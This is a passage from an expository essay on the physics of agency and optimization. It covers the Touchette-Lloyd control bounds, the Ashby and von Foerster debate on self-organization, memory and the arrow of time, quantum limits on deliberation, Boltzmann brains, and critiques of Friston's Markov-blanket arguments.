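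Information doesn't guarantee a reduction in entropy, though. If the bit is initially 1 only 5% of the time, its entropy is 0.29 bits. A controller that acts on every reading from the 10%-error sensor raises this to 0.47 bits, even though the sensor supplies about 0.12 bits of information. Touchette and Lloyd find something similar for a controller that measures a continuous quantity with noise and subtracts the reading to bring the quantity to zero. If the noise varies as much as the quantity itself, subtracting the full reading doesn't reduce the entropy, because the noise replaces the variation that was removed. Subtracting half the reading reduces the entropy by half a bit, which is all the information the reading provides about the quantity.

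Some systems need a steady supply of information just to stay where they are. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 3.7825x(1 − x). They applied small corrections to keep x near 0.7355, which the rule leaves unchanged, although it moves nearby values away. Trajectories that had spread over almost the whole interval gathered around this point and began to wander again as soon as the control stopped. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about x at each step, a controller must take in at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. A controller without a sensor can only add further disturbance.

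### One bit can be worth more than one bit

In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd summarize the theorem by saying that each bit of information lowers the entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. Looking at one switch can still gain more than one bit.

Suppose the ten-switch board has a lever, and all ten switches start at random. In its left position, the lever lowers the first seven switches if the eighth is down. In its right position, it lowers them if the eighth is up. Otherwise it does nothing. Someone who sets the lever without looking at the switches has an even chance of lowering the seven and removes 3.5 bits of entropy. Looking at the eighth switch first and setting the lever to match removes 7 bits, so one bit of information allows 3.5 more bits to be removed.

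The theorem still holds because D is the best open-loop reduction from any initial distribution, not only from the actual one. If the eighth switch were certain to be down, setting the lever to the left would remove 7 bits without any observation, so D is 7 here and the bound is 8. The longer paper defines D this way because an observation changes the distribution the controller faces. How much a bit of information helps the controller depends on the actions available to it.

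This limits what the theorem can establish about agents. *Proof Explained*, a step-by-step account of the proof that compares "blind" policies with "sighted" ones, treats the result as a selection theorem, which infers something about a system's internal structure from its success. If a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, its mutual information with its environment must be at least equal to the excess. This supports the argument that a successful agent needs input, but the person at the lever removes 7 bits when D is also 7, so the theorem doesn't imply that they looked at anything. Mutual information is also much less than a model of the world, since even a thermometer has mutual information with its environment.

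### Control without a goal

Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, the theorem requires no preference ordering, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the states. A controller that always sets the random bit to 1 removes just as much entropy as one that always sets it to 0. The theorem can therefore be applied without inferring the controller's goal, which avoids the problem of choosing a target after the fact.

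But entropy reduction ignores goals, so it misses some of what people mean by optimization. If all ten switches are known to be up and someone lowers the first seven, the entropy is zero before and after. The reduction is therefore zero, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives seven bits for the same outcome. A controller that reliably reaches a bad state also scores as well as one that reliably reaches a good state. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broad class of cost functions, which do rank outcomes.

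The measure also requires someone to supply a distribution over starting states, a list of available actions, and a line between the system and its controller. It removes only one of the four circles in the first section, the one about the target.

### Does an isolated world organize itself?

Around 1960, scientists debated these questions in terms of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1962) made the very strong claim that any isolated system that follows fixed, deterministic laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes his argument. Ashby argued that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system moves from a larger number of states to a smaller number.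 In this sense, every machine that goes to equilibrium selects some states and rejects others, without anyone making a choice.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster had argued nearly the opposite in a 1960 paper, now the first chapter of his *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He told a conference on self-organizing systems, "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" He imagines a finite universe inside a shell that lets no heat through, with a supposedly self-organizing system in one part and its environment in the other. If the system becomes more organized, its entropy falls, so the entropy of the environment must rise by at least as much. If any of the processes are irreversible, the universe as a whole ends up more disorganized.

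To answer the objection that what happens to the rest of the universe shouldn't count against the system, von Foerster shrinks the shell until it encloses only the system. The entropy inside the shell then can't fall, although it may still fall in some smaller region. If someone insists that this smaller region is the real self-organizing system, he shrinks the shell again, and repeats this until nothing is left. He keeps the term "self-organizing" only for systems in close contact with an environment that has available energy and order.

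Ashby's premise is false for reversible laws. The three switches are isolated and follow a fixed law, but they never reach either of their two equilibria, 000 and 111, from any other state. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* makes the same objection to a similar passage in Ashby's *Design for a Brain*. It calls the premise an overstatement, because chaotic systems that conserve energy can pass through essentially all of their phase space without settling down. The notebook still sees merit in Ashby's argument and proposes reworking it with attractors in place of equilibria.

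Ashby assumes that each state has only one successor, which still allows a state to have several predecessors. Some states of the ten-switch board do have several, and the board selects in his sense. His argument applies to worlds with irreversible laws and to the visible part of a system that dissipates energy.

Even then, selection of this kind need not produce "adapted organisms". A ball that settles at the bottom of a valley has also been selected in this sense. Ashby's argument explains why things that persist are common, but not why any of them should be complicated. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* counts very simple attractors as optimization but calls them boring, and reserves the more interesting class for agents.

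Von Foerster is right that the total entropy can't fall, but his shrinking-shell argument doesn't fully support his slogan. An isolated universe can contain organisms for a long time if other parts of it have room for their entropy. The shell is fatal only when it cuts the organism off from those parts. So isolation doesn't rule out Ashby's organisms, but "any isolated system" is wrong, because a system already at equilibrium can't sustain them. Von Foerster argues that our own environment must have order, because its entropy is still increasing and it couldn't lose order it didn't have.

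Von Foerster also gives an example in which the environment supplies only energy, not order. He covers small cubes with magnetized squares, puts them in a box and shakes it. With the right arrangement of poles, the cubes join into a regular structure. He calls this "order from noise". The magnets determine which cubes can stick together, and the shaking brings the cubes into contact. Dissipation matters here too, though he doesn't stress it, because two cubes that snap together would bounce apart again if they didn't lose the energy they gained in doing so.

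Von Foerster and Ashby also disagreed about how to measure order. Von Foerster uses redundancy, 1 − H/Hmax, where H is a system's entropy and Hmax is the largest entropy it could have. The ten-switch board ends with 3 bits out of a possible 10, so its redundancy is 0.7. He accepts that a system can organize itself by growing, so that Hmax rises while H stays the same. Adding three switches that are always down would raise the redundancy to 10/13, or about 0.77. In a 1961 handout, which Principia Cybernetica Web also quotes, Ashby objects that Hmax can rise only if someone redefines the system, and he counts only reductions in H. His restriction seems wise, because adding the three switches changes only what the description includes, yet it raises both the redundancy and Yudkowsky's score, which went from seven bits to ten.

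### Why ergodic dynamics make optimization temporary

A reversible law on a finite number of states permutes them in cycles, so every trajectory eventually returns to its starting state. When the three switches start at 100, with both hidden switches blank, the visible switch goes down for two seconds and comes up on the third, when its old setting has travelled all the way round. With a thousand blank hidden switches, it would stay down for a thousand seconds. Disturbances shorten this time, because each correction moves another setting into the hidden switches, and all of these settings eventually come back.

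If such a law is also ergodic and the states have equal weight, all the states lie on a single cycle, so the fraction of time the system spends in a target in the long run equals the target's share of the states. No mechanism inside the isolated system can increase that fraction, because the mechanism's own condition is part of the state. The mechanism also breaks down and reassembles as the system moves through the cycle.

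The limit applies only in the long run, and for ordinary objects, temporary convergence can outlast anything we could observe. After the ball has come to rest, the molecules could in principle all push together and throw it back up the slope. But for every complete state with the ball back up the slope, there are about 2 to the power of 3.5 × 10²⁰ with the ball at rest and the joule spread among the molecules. An ergodic system visits these two kinds of state in that proportion, so the wait for the ball to return would vastly exceed the age of the universe.

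Optimization usually ends because the system approaches equilibrium. A living thing or a machine uses up differences in its surroundings, such as fuel next to oxygen, or a hot place next to a cold one. An isolated system has a limited stock of these differences, and once they are gone, the visible variables follow whatever the molecules happen to do. A supply from outside postpones this. A plant in sunlight is not isolated, so the ergodic limit doesn't apply to the plant by itself. It would apply to an isolated region that contained the plant, the sun and everything they exchange energy with, if that region's dynamics are ergodic.

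Reversibility prevents the complete state from converging, whether or not the system is ergodic. The law for the three switches isn't ergodic, since it has four separate cycles. A system that starts in 000 stays there forever, but no other state leads to 000. Dissipation lets the visible part of the state converge, but if the system is ergodic, that part can't stay converged forever.

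## The arrow of time, records and copyable information

An optimizing system, such as the ball in the valley, converges on its target in only one direction of time. In the other direction, its trajectories spread out from the target. Agents also depend on the direction of time in that they have records only of the past and can influence only the future.

### A footprint on a beach

When we see a single footprint on an otherwise smooth beach, we infer that someone walked there earlier, not that someone will walk there later. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have an influential explanation of this difference that combines deterministic, time-symmetric laws with two assumptions. The Past Hypothesis states that the very early universe had very low entropy. A probability postulate gives equal weight to every detailed state compatible with that beginning. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic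 Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) sets out and criticizes this explanation.

If we leave out the Past Hypothesis and give equal weight to every detailed state compatible with the beach as it is now, the footprint will fade in nearly all of them. But the laws work the same way backwards, so in nearly all of them the footprint also emerged from smoother sand, without anyone stepping there. The Past Hypothesis matters because a low-entropy beginning makes such histories extremely improbable compared with histories that contain a walker.

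A footprint in sand is informative only if the sand was smooth before the walker came. Albert and Loewer call this condition the ready state. Knowing that the sand was in its ready state seems to require another record, which had its own ready state, and so on. They stop the regress at the beginning of the universe. Albert thinks the low-entropy beginning makes ready states likely and that our habits of inference already reflect this, so we can read a footprint without thinking about cosmology.

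The same records help to explain why we influence the future more than the past. Suppose the walker had turned left instead of right, and the present differed only in the few things in her brain that decide this. Yesterday's photographs and newspapers would be unchanged and, given a low-entropy beginning, would still make it likely that yesterday went as it did. There are few if any records of tomorrow, so the small change in her brain can grow into large differences tomorrow. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) explains the asymmetry of influence in this way. If the laws are deterministic, some details of the past would also have had to be different. According to *Strong Determinism* (2022), Loewer accepts this and concludes that we do influence the past, but only microscopically. Because this explanation of influence relies on records, any gap in the explanation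 of records is also a gap in the explanation of influence.

### What makes a trace

In *Memory and entropy* (2020), Carlo Rovelli asks how traces can form when nobody plans them. He imagines a closed room where heavy balls bounce around fast, losing almost no energy, and pendulums hang nearly still from the ceiling. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum, which swings widely until friction stops it. Someone who sees a swinging pendulum can infer that a ball hit it recently, but learns nothing about the next collision.

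Rovelli gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for traces:

- The two systems interact so weakly that they don't reach a common temperature during the period in question.
- The system that leaves the trace is hotter than the one that keeps it. Here this means that the balls have more energy on average than the pendulums.
- The system that keeps the trace takes longer to settle down than the memory has to last.

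If the temperatures were equal, a collision would be as likely to take energy from a pendulum as to add it, so a swinging pendulum would not be evidence of a past collision. The third condition explains why people leave footprints in sand but not in the sea, where the hole made by a foot closes almost immediately.

The footprint doesn't depend on literal temperature, since a cold boot leaves a mark in warm sand. Rovelli expects his scheme to extend to other imbalances, such as pressure differences. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), the condition for a footprint is that the step carries more energy than the sand's thermal energy, and that the sand then dissipates the step's energy slowly.

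He also derives a limit on the information I that such a memory can hold:

I < [C(Tₑ − Tₘ)² / (k Tₑ Tₘ)] × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ)).

Here Tₑ and Tₘ are the temperatures of the environment and the memory, C is the memory's heat capacity, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The memory settles in a time τₘ, and the two systems approach a common temperature in a time τₑₘ. For a quarter of a gram of water at 300 kelvin in surroundings at 310 kelvin, with τₘ one hundredth of τₑₘ, the limit is about 10¹⁸ bits. Like Landauer's minimum, this limit is far from being a practical constraint. But it falls with the square of the temperature difference and reaches zero when the temperatures are equal.

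Our universe meets these conditions because many of its parts interact weakly and reach equilibrium slowly. Rovelli's main example is hydrogen. The early universe expanded and cooled too quickly for hydrogen and helium to stay in equilibrium. Stars now release some of the energy this left behind, and that energy sustains life on Earth.

### Which memories need the second law

Wolpert and Kipper define a memory system as anything whose present state carries information about something outside it at another time. This definition allows memories of the future. Someone who knows which program a computer is running can use the contents of one part of its memory to work out what another part held earlier or will hold later. Such a memory doesn't depend on the second law, but it works only if its user knows the rest of the system in detail and the system is protected from outside disturbance. Weather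 forecasts work similarly, but *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* points out that they become unreliable beyond about a week, whereas weather records can last for millennia.

We can learn about a walker from a footprint without simulating the whole beach. Wolpert and Kipper's formal account of this inference uses three times: before the last high tide, just after it, and now. It requires the present pattern in the sand to meet two main conditions.

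1. If the sand was smooth just after the tide, the present pattern carries a lot of information about what happened next.
2. Given the present pattern, the sand before the tide was almost certainly in a state that waves could smooth, without a pit tens of metres deep, for example. From almost any such state, the tide leaves the sand smooth.

They prove that the present pattern is then informative by itself, under a simplifying assumption. This also stops the regress, because we don't need a record of the beach before the tide if the tide would have smoothed the beach anyway.

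The tide turns many different surface patterns into the same one, so by the second law the waves and the beach together must gain entropy. In Flint's terms, the waves and the beach are an optimizing system with smooth sand as its target. Records like footprints therefore depend on the same kind of convergence as a ball coming to rest.

This account differs from Albert and Loewer's in where it puts the increase in entropy. Their examples are things whose own entropy is increasing, such as a half-melted block of ice. Wolpert and Kipper object that the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates waste heat, so its own entropy stays roughly constant or even falls, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than about the weather five weeks from now. A ready state also doesn't have to be unusually orderly. If stones on a cave floor spell "Help!", we infer that someone moved them from a ready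 state in which they were scattered at random.

In *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013), Leonard Mlodinow and Todd Brun also looked for the arrow in the thing remembered. Their example is a rotor that counts the particles crossing from one side of a container to the other. The mechanics allow the rotor's position to match future crossings instead of past ones. But if the particles have a thermodynamic arrow, a memory of their future could work for only one exact configuration of the particles. Their argument covers memories that give off no heat, but not the weather, because it assumes that the thing remembered has its own arrow.

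Wolpert and Kipper's version seems better, but it is incomplete. They say that every footprint-like memory they know of uses the second law, but they don't prove that all such memories must. Their argument that human memory is of this kind relies partly on the fact that we remember only the past, which is what they set out to explain. They are sympathetic to deriving the second law from the Past Hypothesis, but they find the existing derivations informal and flawed. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) instead assumes a direction of causation and derives the other arrows in a reversible toy model. This leaves open whether causation itself presupposes agents.

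### Choice and entropy

When two balls collide elastically, we say the first changes the later motion of the second. We could equally hold the later motion fixed and say the collision changes the earlier motion. Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) uses this example to show that the collision has no direction in time. A walker's choice between turning left and turning right does have a direction in time, because the two options lead from the same large-scale past to different large-scale futures.

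Rovelli's model of choice is his model of memory with the roles exchanged, so that the agent leaves a trace on the world. The agent is a hot system that occasionally touches one of N colder parts of the world at random and gives it an amount of heat Q. Picking one part out of N produces log₂ N bits of information. If the agent has temperature T_a and the world has temperature T_w, entropy rises by Q/T_w − Q/T_a. Rovelli argues that this increase is the only possible source of the information, so log₂ N must be smaller than the increase measured in bits. At equal temperatures the increase is zero, so no choice is possible.

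A hot stone tumbling among cold ones satisfies the model without observing or preferring anything, so the model does little to explain purpose. Rovelli also makes an exception for choices that follow from large-scale facts. A chess computer's rules determine its move, so on his account the choice itself produces no entropy (though a real computer gives off heat for other reasons). The more completely a goal and a set of observations determine an action, the less his limit applies to it, and theorists of agency mostly want to explain actions of that kind. His argument is more convincing about effects, because an action has to leave a lasting mark on the large-scale world, and that requires the same imbalance and slow settling as a footprint.

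Appealing to the low-entropy past may also be circular, because entropy depends on the choice of large-scale variables. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, conjectures that any generic motion of a rich enough system satisfies the second law, in either direction of time, for some choice of variables. The past might then have low entropy only relative to the variables through which creatures like us interact with the world. If so, the low-entropy past can't explain why those variables are the right ones. *Agency in Physics* sets this conjecture aside and takes the low-entropy past as given.

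### Why deliberation needs copies

A record that can be used only once is not much use for planning. Suppose a walker must decide whether to cross the beach now or wait for the next low tide. She has to copy information about the tide into her model of the world, then run the model once for each option. If the first run used up the model, she couldn't evaluate the second option. She also has to keep the first result so she can compare it with the second. We hardly notice these requirements because ordinary information is so easy to copy.

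*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) argues that no purely quantum system can do everything an agent must: build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably carry out the best one. "Purely quantum" here means that the system has not settled into any preferred set of distinguishable states.

Their argument starts from the no-cloning theorem. A quantum bit can be in the state 0, the state 1, or a superposition α0 + β1, where the squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Suppose a machine copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. Quantum operations are linear, which means that they act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine turns α0 + β1 into

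α00 + β11.

Two real copies would instead be in the state

(α0 + β1)(α0 + β1) = α²00 + αβ01 + βα10 + β²11.

These agree only if α or β is zero. The machine can copy 0 and 1 perfectly, but not a superposition of them.

An agent could use imperfect copies. The best method that works equally well for every state makes M copies, each with a fidelity of (2M + 1)/(3M), where fidelity is the probability that a copy passes a test for being the original. This is 5/6 for two copies and 7/10 for ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of copies grows. Even a state picked at random has an average fidelity of 1/2. So an agent's information about each option gets worse as it compares more options.

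Even unlimited perfect copies don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent tests two actions on separate copies and uses the results to decide what to do to a third. If its mechanism performs the first action when only the first test succeeds, and the second action when only the second test succeeds, then by linearity it performs a combination of both when the results are in superposition. In one of Adlam and colleagues' examples, the agent wants a quantum bit to be 0 and can flip it or leave it alone. The bit starts with a 3/4 chance of being found in 0. Leaving it alone would give a fidelity of 0.75, but deliberating gives 0.625. Four circuits they tried on 26 starting states gave an average fidelity of about 2/3.

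Deliberation works perfectly if the agent knows in advance that every state will be either 0 or 1. Large objects come close to this because of decoherence, in which constant interaction with the surroundings makes them settle into distinguishable states, usually of position. This is why any number of people can look at a footprint without using it up. The result therefore allows agents in a quantum universe, but only if that universe contains states they can copy. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on a demanding definition of agency. A thermostat doesn't compare alternatives, so their argument from deliberation doesn't apply to it.

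### Replicators that nobody designed

The first agents on Earth had no designer. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, asks what the laws of physics must permit for accurate reproduction to be possible if those laws contain no design for organisms. Constructor theory states physical laws in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and remains able to do it again, such as a catalyst or, approximately, a car factory. Under what Marletto calls no-design laws, common raw materials can perform only simple tasks with limited accuracy, and they never produce a good constructor for a complex task by themselves.

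Her argument runs as follows.

1. Since the laws contain no design for the product, an accurate constructor must work through simple steps that aren't specific to it. Something in the constructor must specify which steps to take, and this is the recipe.
2. Constructors wear out, so the recipe has to outlast any one of them. The laws can't supply a new one, and a recipe for making the recipe would start a regress. The only option left is to copy the recipe blindly, piece by piece.
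3. Copying introduces errors. Correcting them requires pieces with separate allowed values. If a switch has slipped slightly from "up", we can push it back, but if a dial can point anywhere, a small error looks like another valid setting.

The laws must therefore allow digital information, held in states that can be copied and changed into one another. Marletto finds no other condition besides enough time, energy and raw materials. An accurate self-reproducer consists of a replicator, which holds the recipe, and a vehicle, which copies the recipe and follows it to build a new vehicle. In a bacterium, the DNA is the replicator and the rest of the cell is the vehicle. Natural selection can begin with much cruder replicators, such as short strands of RNA, which are simple and inaccurate enough to form by chance.

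The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in 1961 that only a vanishing fraction of possible quantum laws would make a specialized organism reproduce, so the actual laws would have to be tailored for it. Marletto replies that a law can be mathematically rare without containing the design of anything. Wigner's argument would also rule out every other kind of specialized construction. The no-cloning theorem does not prevent reproduction either, because a bacterium's offspring need not be an exact copy of its parent's quantum state to be another bacterium.

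Marletto shows that undesigned replicators are possible, not that they are likely, and a replicator is not yet an agent. Her conclusion that a recipe is necessary also depends on how she defines no-design laws. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) proposes experiments on the link between the persistence of life and information of this kind, but acknowledges that they wouldn't verify constructor theory as a whole.

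### Could an agent appear at equilibrium?

Rovelli concludes in *Agency in Physics* that a fully thermalized world cannot contain memories or agents. This is true of its typical states, but an isolated ergodic world eventually fluctuates into all its other states too. Physicists call an observer that forms in such a fluctuation a Boltzmann brain.

We can estimate how rare such an agent would be. If all detailed states have equal weight, the world is in any large-scale condition whose entropy is b bits below the maximum for about 2⁻ᵇ of the time. When the world contains an agent that needs a thousand blank bits of memory, its entropy is at least a thousand bits below the maximum. Such an agent therefore exists for at most about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the time, even if the rest of the agent doesn't lower the entropy further.

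The parts of an agent that forms by a random fluctuation at equilibrium might hold together for a while, since a solid object can take a long time to fall apart. But the agent can act only until it runs out of blank memory or fuel, and an equilibrium world has no way to replenish them. Each additional blank bit makes the fluctuation half as frequent, so among agents that differ only in their blank memory, the average one can record one bit more than the minimum needed to count as an agent. An agent that uses one watt at 300 kelvin needs another joule for each additional second of operation, which is equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Agents with fuel for one more second are rarer by a factor of 2 raised to that number, so nearly all of them would stop almost immediately.

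Their memories would also be unreliable. At equilibrium, a footprint in sand most probably formed by a random fluctuation, in the reverse of the way it later fades, without anyone having walked there. A fluctuated agent could have a boundary, a model and goals, and so briefly satisfy Dovetail's description, but its model would match anything outside it only by further luck. In the first section's terms, a low-entropy past is an existence condition for agents that last and have reliable records.

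A large enough fluctuation could include a real history. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* discusses the Boltzmann–Schuetz hypothesis, an old proposal that our whole observed world is such a fluctuation. Its inhabitants would call the direction in which entropy increases "the future". But a lone brain requires a much smaller fluctuation than a world with a history, so lone brains should be far more common. *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* (2015) describes a similar problem in cosmology, where thermal fluctuations in de Sitter space, a kind of expanding empty universe, can produce far more Boltzmann brains than there are ordinary observers.

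We can't settle the matter just by checking our records, since a fluctuation could have produced those too. *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) warns that arguments about Boltzmann brains, the Past Hypothesis, the second law and the reliability of data often depend on one another without anyone noticing. Someone who cites records as evidence for a low-entropy past, and then cites the low-entropy past to show that records are reliable, is arguing in a circle.

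## Locality and weak coupling: where the agent ends and the environment begins

For both the controller with its sensor and the walker on the beach, the boundary between agent and environment was given. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, for example, applies only after someone has separated the system from its controller. It is much less clear where to draw the boundary for a physical agent.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. Emmy acts in the real world, and she is part of the environment she is trying to change. Agents like Emmy are "embedded". Unlike Alexei, they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of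 the same kind of parts as everything around them.

When Emmy picks up a cup, her output could be the motion of the cup, the motion of her hand, or the signals in the nerves of her arm. Deciding what counts as her output is harder if a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, because the two will choose alike. Whether Emmy controls one robot or both then depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

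Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence assumes an agent with a clear boundary, which already determines what kinds of interaction are possible. The definition leaves out the possibly gradual processes that form this boundary. Weinbaum and Veitas also call these processes a kind of intelligence. One can doubt that claim and still agree that the definition should account for how boundaries form.

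### Why some divisions are better than others

Suppose ten switches sit in a row, and the next setting of each depends only on its own current setting and those of its neighbours. There are nine links between neighbours. Dividing the row in the middle cuts one of them, so someone who wants to predict the first five switches needs to watch only the sixth. Separating the odd-numbered switches from the even-numbered ones cuts all nine. But if every switch influenced every other equally, there would be 45 links, and any division into two groups of five would cut 25. Without locality, no division of the world into groups of a given size is better than any other.

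Locality also favours compact regions. On a large square grid where each cell interacts with its four neighbours, a ten-by-ten block has 180 internal links and 40 across its edge. A hundred cells with no two adjacent have no internal links and 400 to the outside.

Links also differ in strength. Soup in a vacuum flask exchanges heat with the surrounding air much more slowly than soup in a tin cup. Whether coupling counts as weak depends on the timescale, because the soup in the flask is nearly isolated over a minute but not over a week. Weak coupling also doesn't pick out a single boundary, since a cell, an organ and a whole animal each interact more strongly within themselves than with their surroundings.

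### A boundary defined by probabilities

One way to make "boundary" precise is to ask what an observer could learn through it. Let x be the state of the inside, y the state of the outside, and b the state of the boundary. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Once we know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables in which arrows represent influence. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (those it influences) and the other parents of its children. The other parents are included because knowing the state of a common child makes its parents informative about each other. For example, if a lamp lights only when at least one of two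 switches is up, and we see that the lamp is lit and one switch is down, we know that the other is up.

Consider an unheated hut. Let y be how far the outdoor temperature is above its average, b the same for the wall, and x the same for the air inside. Suppose that y is random with variance 1, that the wall's temperature is the outdoor temperature plus independent noise of variance 1, and that the indoor temperature is the wall's plus more such noise. All the distributions are Gaussian, or bell-shaped. In the order y, b, x, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

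| Covariance | y | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 |

| Inverse | y | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| x | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The covariance of inside and outside is 1, which makes their correlation 1/√3, or about 0.58. Yet the corresponding entry of the inverse is 0. To see why, write out the joint probability density, which is proportional to

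exp(−½[y² + (b − y)² + (x − b)²]).

The expression in square brackets expands to 2y² − 2by + 2b² − 2bx + x². The diagonal entries of the inverse matrix are the coefficients of the squares, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of the corresponding product. The entry for x and y is 0 because there is no xy term. If we fix b, the density is therefore a function of x times a function of y, as the definition requires. For Gaussian variables, a zero in this position is equivalent to a Markov blanket.

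### Friston's claim

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives such boundaries a much larger role. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that short-range forces make Markov blankets almost inevitable, and that anything with a blanket will appear to infer what is happening outside it. This is the claim about boundaries in the free energy principle, his general theory of living things.

He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences and the inside doesn't, and active states, which the inside influences and the outside doesn't. In a cell, the membrane could provide the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath it could provide the active states.

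1. Take a noisy system that is ergodic, so that the time it spends in each state settles down to a fixed probability. On average, the system moves towards its more probable states, though it may circle on the way, like a walker on a winding mountain path.
2. The outside affects the inside only through the blanket. The motion of the inside therefore can't depend on the actual state of the outside, only on an average over the outside states that are likely given the blanket.
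3. Let each inside state x stand for a probability distribution q(y|x) over outside states, which we can read as a belief. Friston claims that the inside and the active states then move so as to reduce the free energy, F = −ln p(b, x) + D, where D measures how far the belief is from the correct distribution p(y|b, x). D is zero only if the two are equal, and he concludes that they are.

Ergodicity is an obstacle to lasting optimization in an isolated world whose states all have equal weight. But Friston's systems are noisy, and their states can have very unequal probabilities, so the systems can spend most of their time in a small target set.

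If the hut's wall is 2 degrees above its average temperature, the most likely indoor temperature is also 2 degrees above average, and the most likely outdoor temperature is 1 degree above. The outdoor deviation is always half the indoor one, so we can read the likeliest indoor temperature as an estimate of the outdoor temperature. In this sense the hut performs "inference", but nobody would call it an agent. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) say in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* that any system that keeps itself within some characteristic states can be described as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. They call this description "somewhat tautological" and note that nobody has established a comparable one for certain open systems, including some in which chemicals react and diffuse.

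### Does local interaction produce a blanket?

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that Friston and his colleagues have defined the blanket in two ways. One definition concerns the dynamics and requires that inside and outside don't influence each other directly. The other concerns the long-run probabilities and requires that inside and outside be independent given the blanket's present state. The paper gives counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other.

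A simple case shows why the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose two rooms share a wall that contains heating pipes. The wall's temperature b fluctuates randomly around its average and tends to return to it. Each room tends towards its own average too, but the wall also pulls it with strength c:

db/dt = −b + noise, dx/dt = −x + cb + noise, dy/dt = −y + cb + noise.

The three noises are independent and equally strong, scaled so that b has variance 1. The rooms don't influence each other directly. In the long run, their temperatures have covariance c²/2. If we know the wall's present temperature, a covariance of c²/4 remains. With c = 1, knowing the wall's temperature reduces the correlation between the rooms from 0.33 to 0.2.

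The remaining correlation comes from the past. If the wall was hot an hour ago and has since cooled, both rooms may still be warm, and we can't tell that from the wall's present temperature.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, study such linear systems in general. When the couplings are weak, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix linking inside and outside is zero if products of two couplings are ignored, but usually nonzero when they are included. Exact blankets occur only for special combinations of couplings. The further conditions in Friston's derivation are even harder to meet, because they require inside and outside to interact with the blanket symmetrically. Aguilera and colleagues think this is unlikely for living things, whose exchanges with their surroundings are typically asymmetric.

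Weak coupling makes the wall a nearly exact blanket between the two rooms only because it leaves little covariance to screen off. Making c smaller reduces the covariance that remains after conditioning on the wall's present temperature, but it reduces the original covariance just as fast. However weak the coupling is, conditioning removes only half of the covariance.

A better fix is to condition on the whole history of the boundary. If we know every past temperature of the wall, each room is a separate system with a known heat source, so the rooms are independent. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define blankets this way and accept that systems with the right dynamics generally lack a blanket in their long-run probabilities.

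This repair can fail if the two rooms also warm the wall. If the wall heated up more than usual while the left room was cold, then the right room was probably warm. Knowing the wall's history therefore makes the rooms dependent, just as knowing the lamp was lit made its two switches dependent. Friston's division avoids this because only one side directly influences each part of the blanket. Beck and Ramstead's general equations allow both sides to act on the same boundary variable, in which case the independence they state doesn't follow.

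### Does a blanket produce inference?

Even when both kinds of blanket are present, the third step of Friston's argument has a gap. His equations require D to stay constant as the inside and active states vary, but Biehl and colleagues object that D can be constant without being zero, so the belief need not match the correct distribution. They also construct a system for which no suitable belief q(y|x) exists. If the belief may depend on the blanket as well as the inside, the claim is true but trivial, because the belief can then be defined as the correct distribution. They add that these problems don't conclusively rule out the general ideas behind the principle, and that their criticism doesn't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start.

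Aguilera and colleagues find another gap in Friston's argument, which describes the average motion of a system over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state. This differs from how the most likely state changes along any one trajectory, which depends on the system's history and on noise. In their simulations, even very small noise made the two diverge. With weak couplings, they agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. Some defenders reply that the inference occurs only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximize their fitness on average, which may be true but is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

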